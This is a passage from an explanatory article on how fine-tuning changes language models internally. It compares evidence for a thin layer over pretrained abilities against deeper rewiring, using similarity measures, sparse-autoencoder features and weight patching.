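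The researchers found something similar in models that write children's stories. They fine-tuned one model to stop using plot twists until 12% of its stories had one, the same share as for a model that had never trained on twists. They then trained both models to write twists. After 30 steps, twists appeared in 56% of the first model's stories and 31% of the second's. The first model had evidently kept something useful from pretraining. The researchers warn that fine-tuning a model for an unrelated purpose could undo its safety training in the same way.

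The wrapper was clearest when fine-tuning used a learning rate about a hundredth of the pretraining rate. At a tenth of the pretraining rate, fine-tuning did not always leave the original ability intact, even in these simple models. In some of them, the ability was harder to recover, especially when it was of little use for the new task.

These experiments also show why the amount the weights change is a poor measure of how much the behavior changes. A few neurons determined which letter the model counted. In Vergara-Browne and colleagues' terms, a very short program can have a large effect. But the weights in Marin's models grew with almost no effect on the pretraining loss.

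### Evidence of deeper change

Other studies have found changes that are hard to describe as a thin layer. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) tracked the components that carry out a task and the connections between them. Across three tasks, fine-tuning changed the connections at two to three times the rate of the components. A network can therefore keep most of its components but connect them differently. *Automatic or Controlled?* (2026) cites earlier work in which instruction tuning changed how attention heads relate words in a request. It also reports that tuning changes how models process repeated items.

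How large the change appears depends on the measure. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B separately on four tasks and compared hidden states by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in exactly the same direction. It stayed at or above 0.96. Chopra then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a hidden state down into a small number of features, many of which people can interpret. After training on a task about whether one sentence follows from another, the results were:

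| Layer (of 26) | Similarity of hidden states | Similarity of features |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7 | 0.996 | 0.874 |
| 13 | 0.992 | 0.830 |
| 22 | 0.960 | 0.557 |

The lower figures may exaggerate the change. A feature counts as active only above a threshold, so a small shift can switch it on or off. The autoencoder was also built for the model as it was before this fine-tuning. The starting model had already been instruction-tuned, so the experiment does not show what happens when a base model first becomes an assistant.

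However, hidden states with a similarity of 0.96 can still differ enough to change a network's answers. Two such states of equal length differ by about 28% of their length. Suppose every hidden state has a shared part of length 10 and a perpendicular part of length 1.4 that carries the answer to a yes-or-no question. Reversing the second part would change every answer, but the old and new states would still have a similarity of 0.96. Real networks can also lose knowledge while staying similar by some measures. In Zucchet and colleagues' small model, recall of old facts collapsed while the attention patterns stayed stable.

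Hidden states also can't show where training stored a new behavior, because a component may only be passing on a signal from elsewhere. To address this, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, copied tuned weights into a base model, one attention head or neuron at a time, and measured how much each copy restored an internal signal of instruction following. They had found this signal by comparing the tuned model's hidden states with and without an instruction.

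Components in early layers appeared to supply the signal, attention heads in the middle layers gathered and routed it, and later components turned it into a response. The early layers may therefore matter for instruction following even though their weights change least. However, the scores for individual components measure only how much of the internal signal returned, so they do not show how many more instructions the base model could follow.
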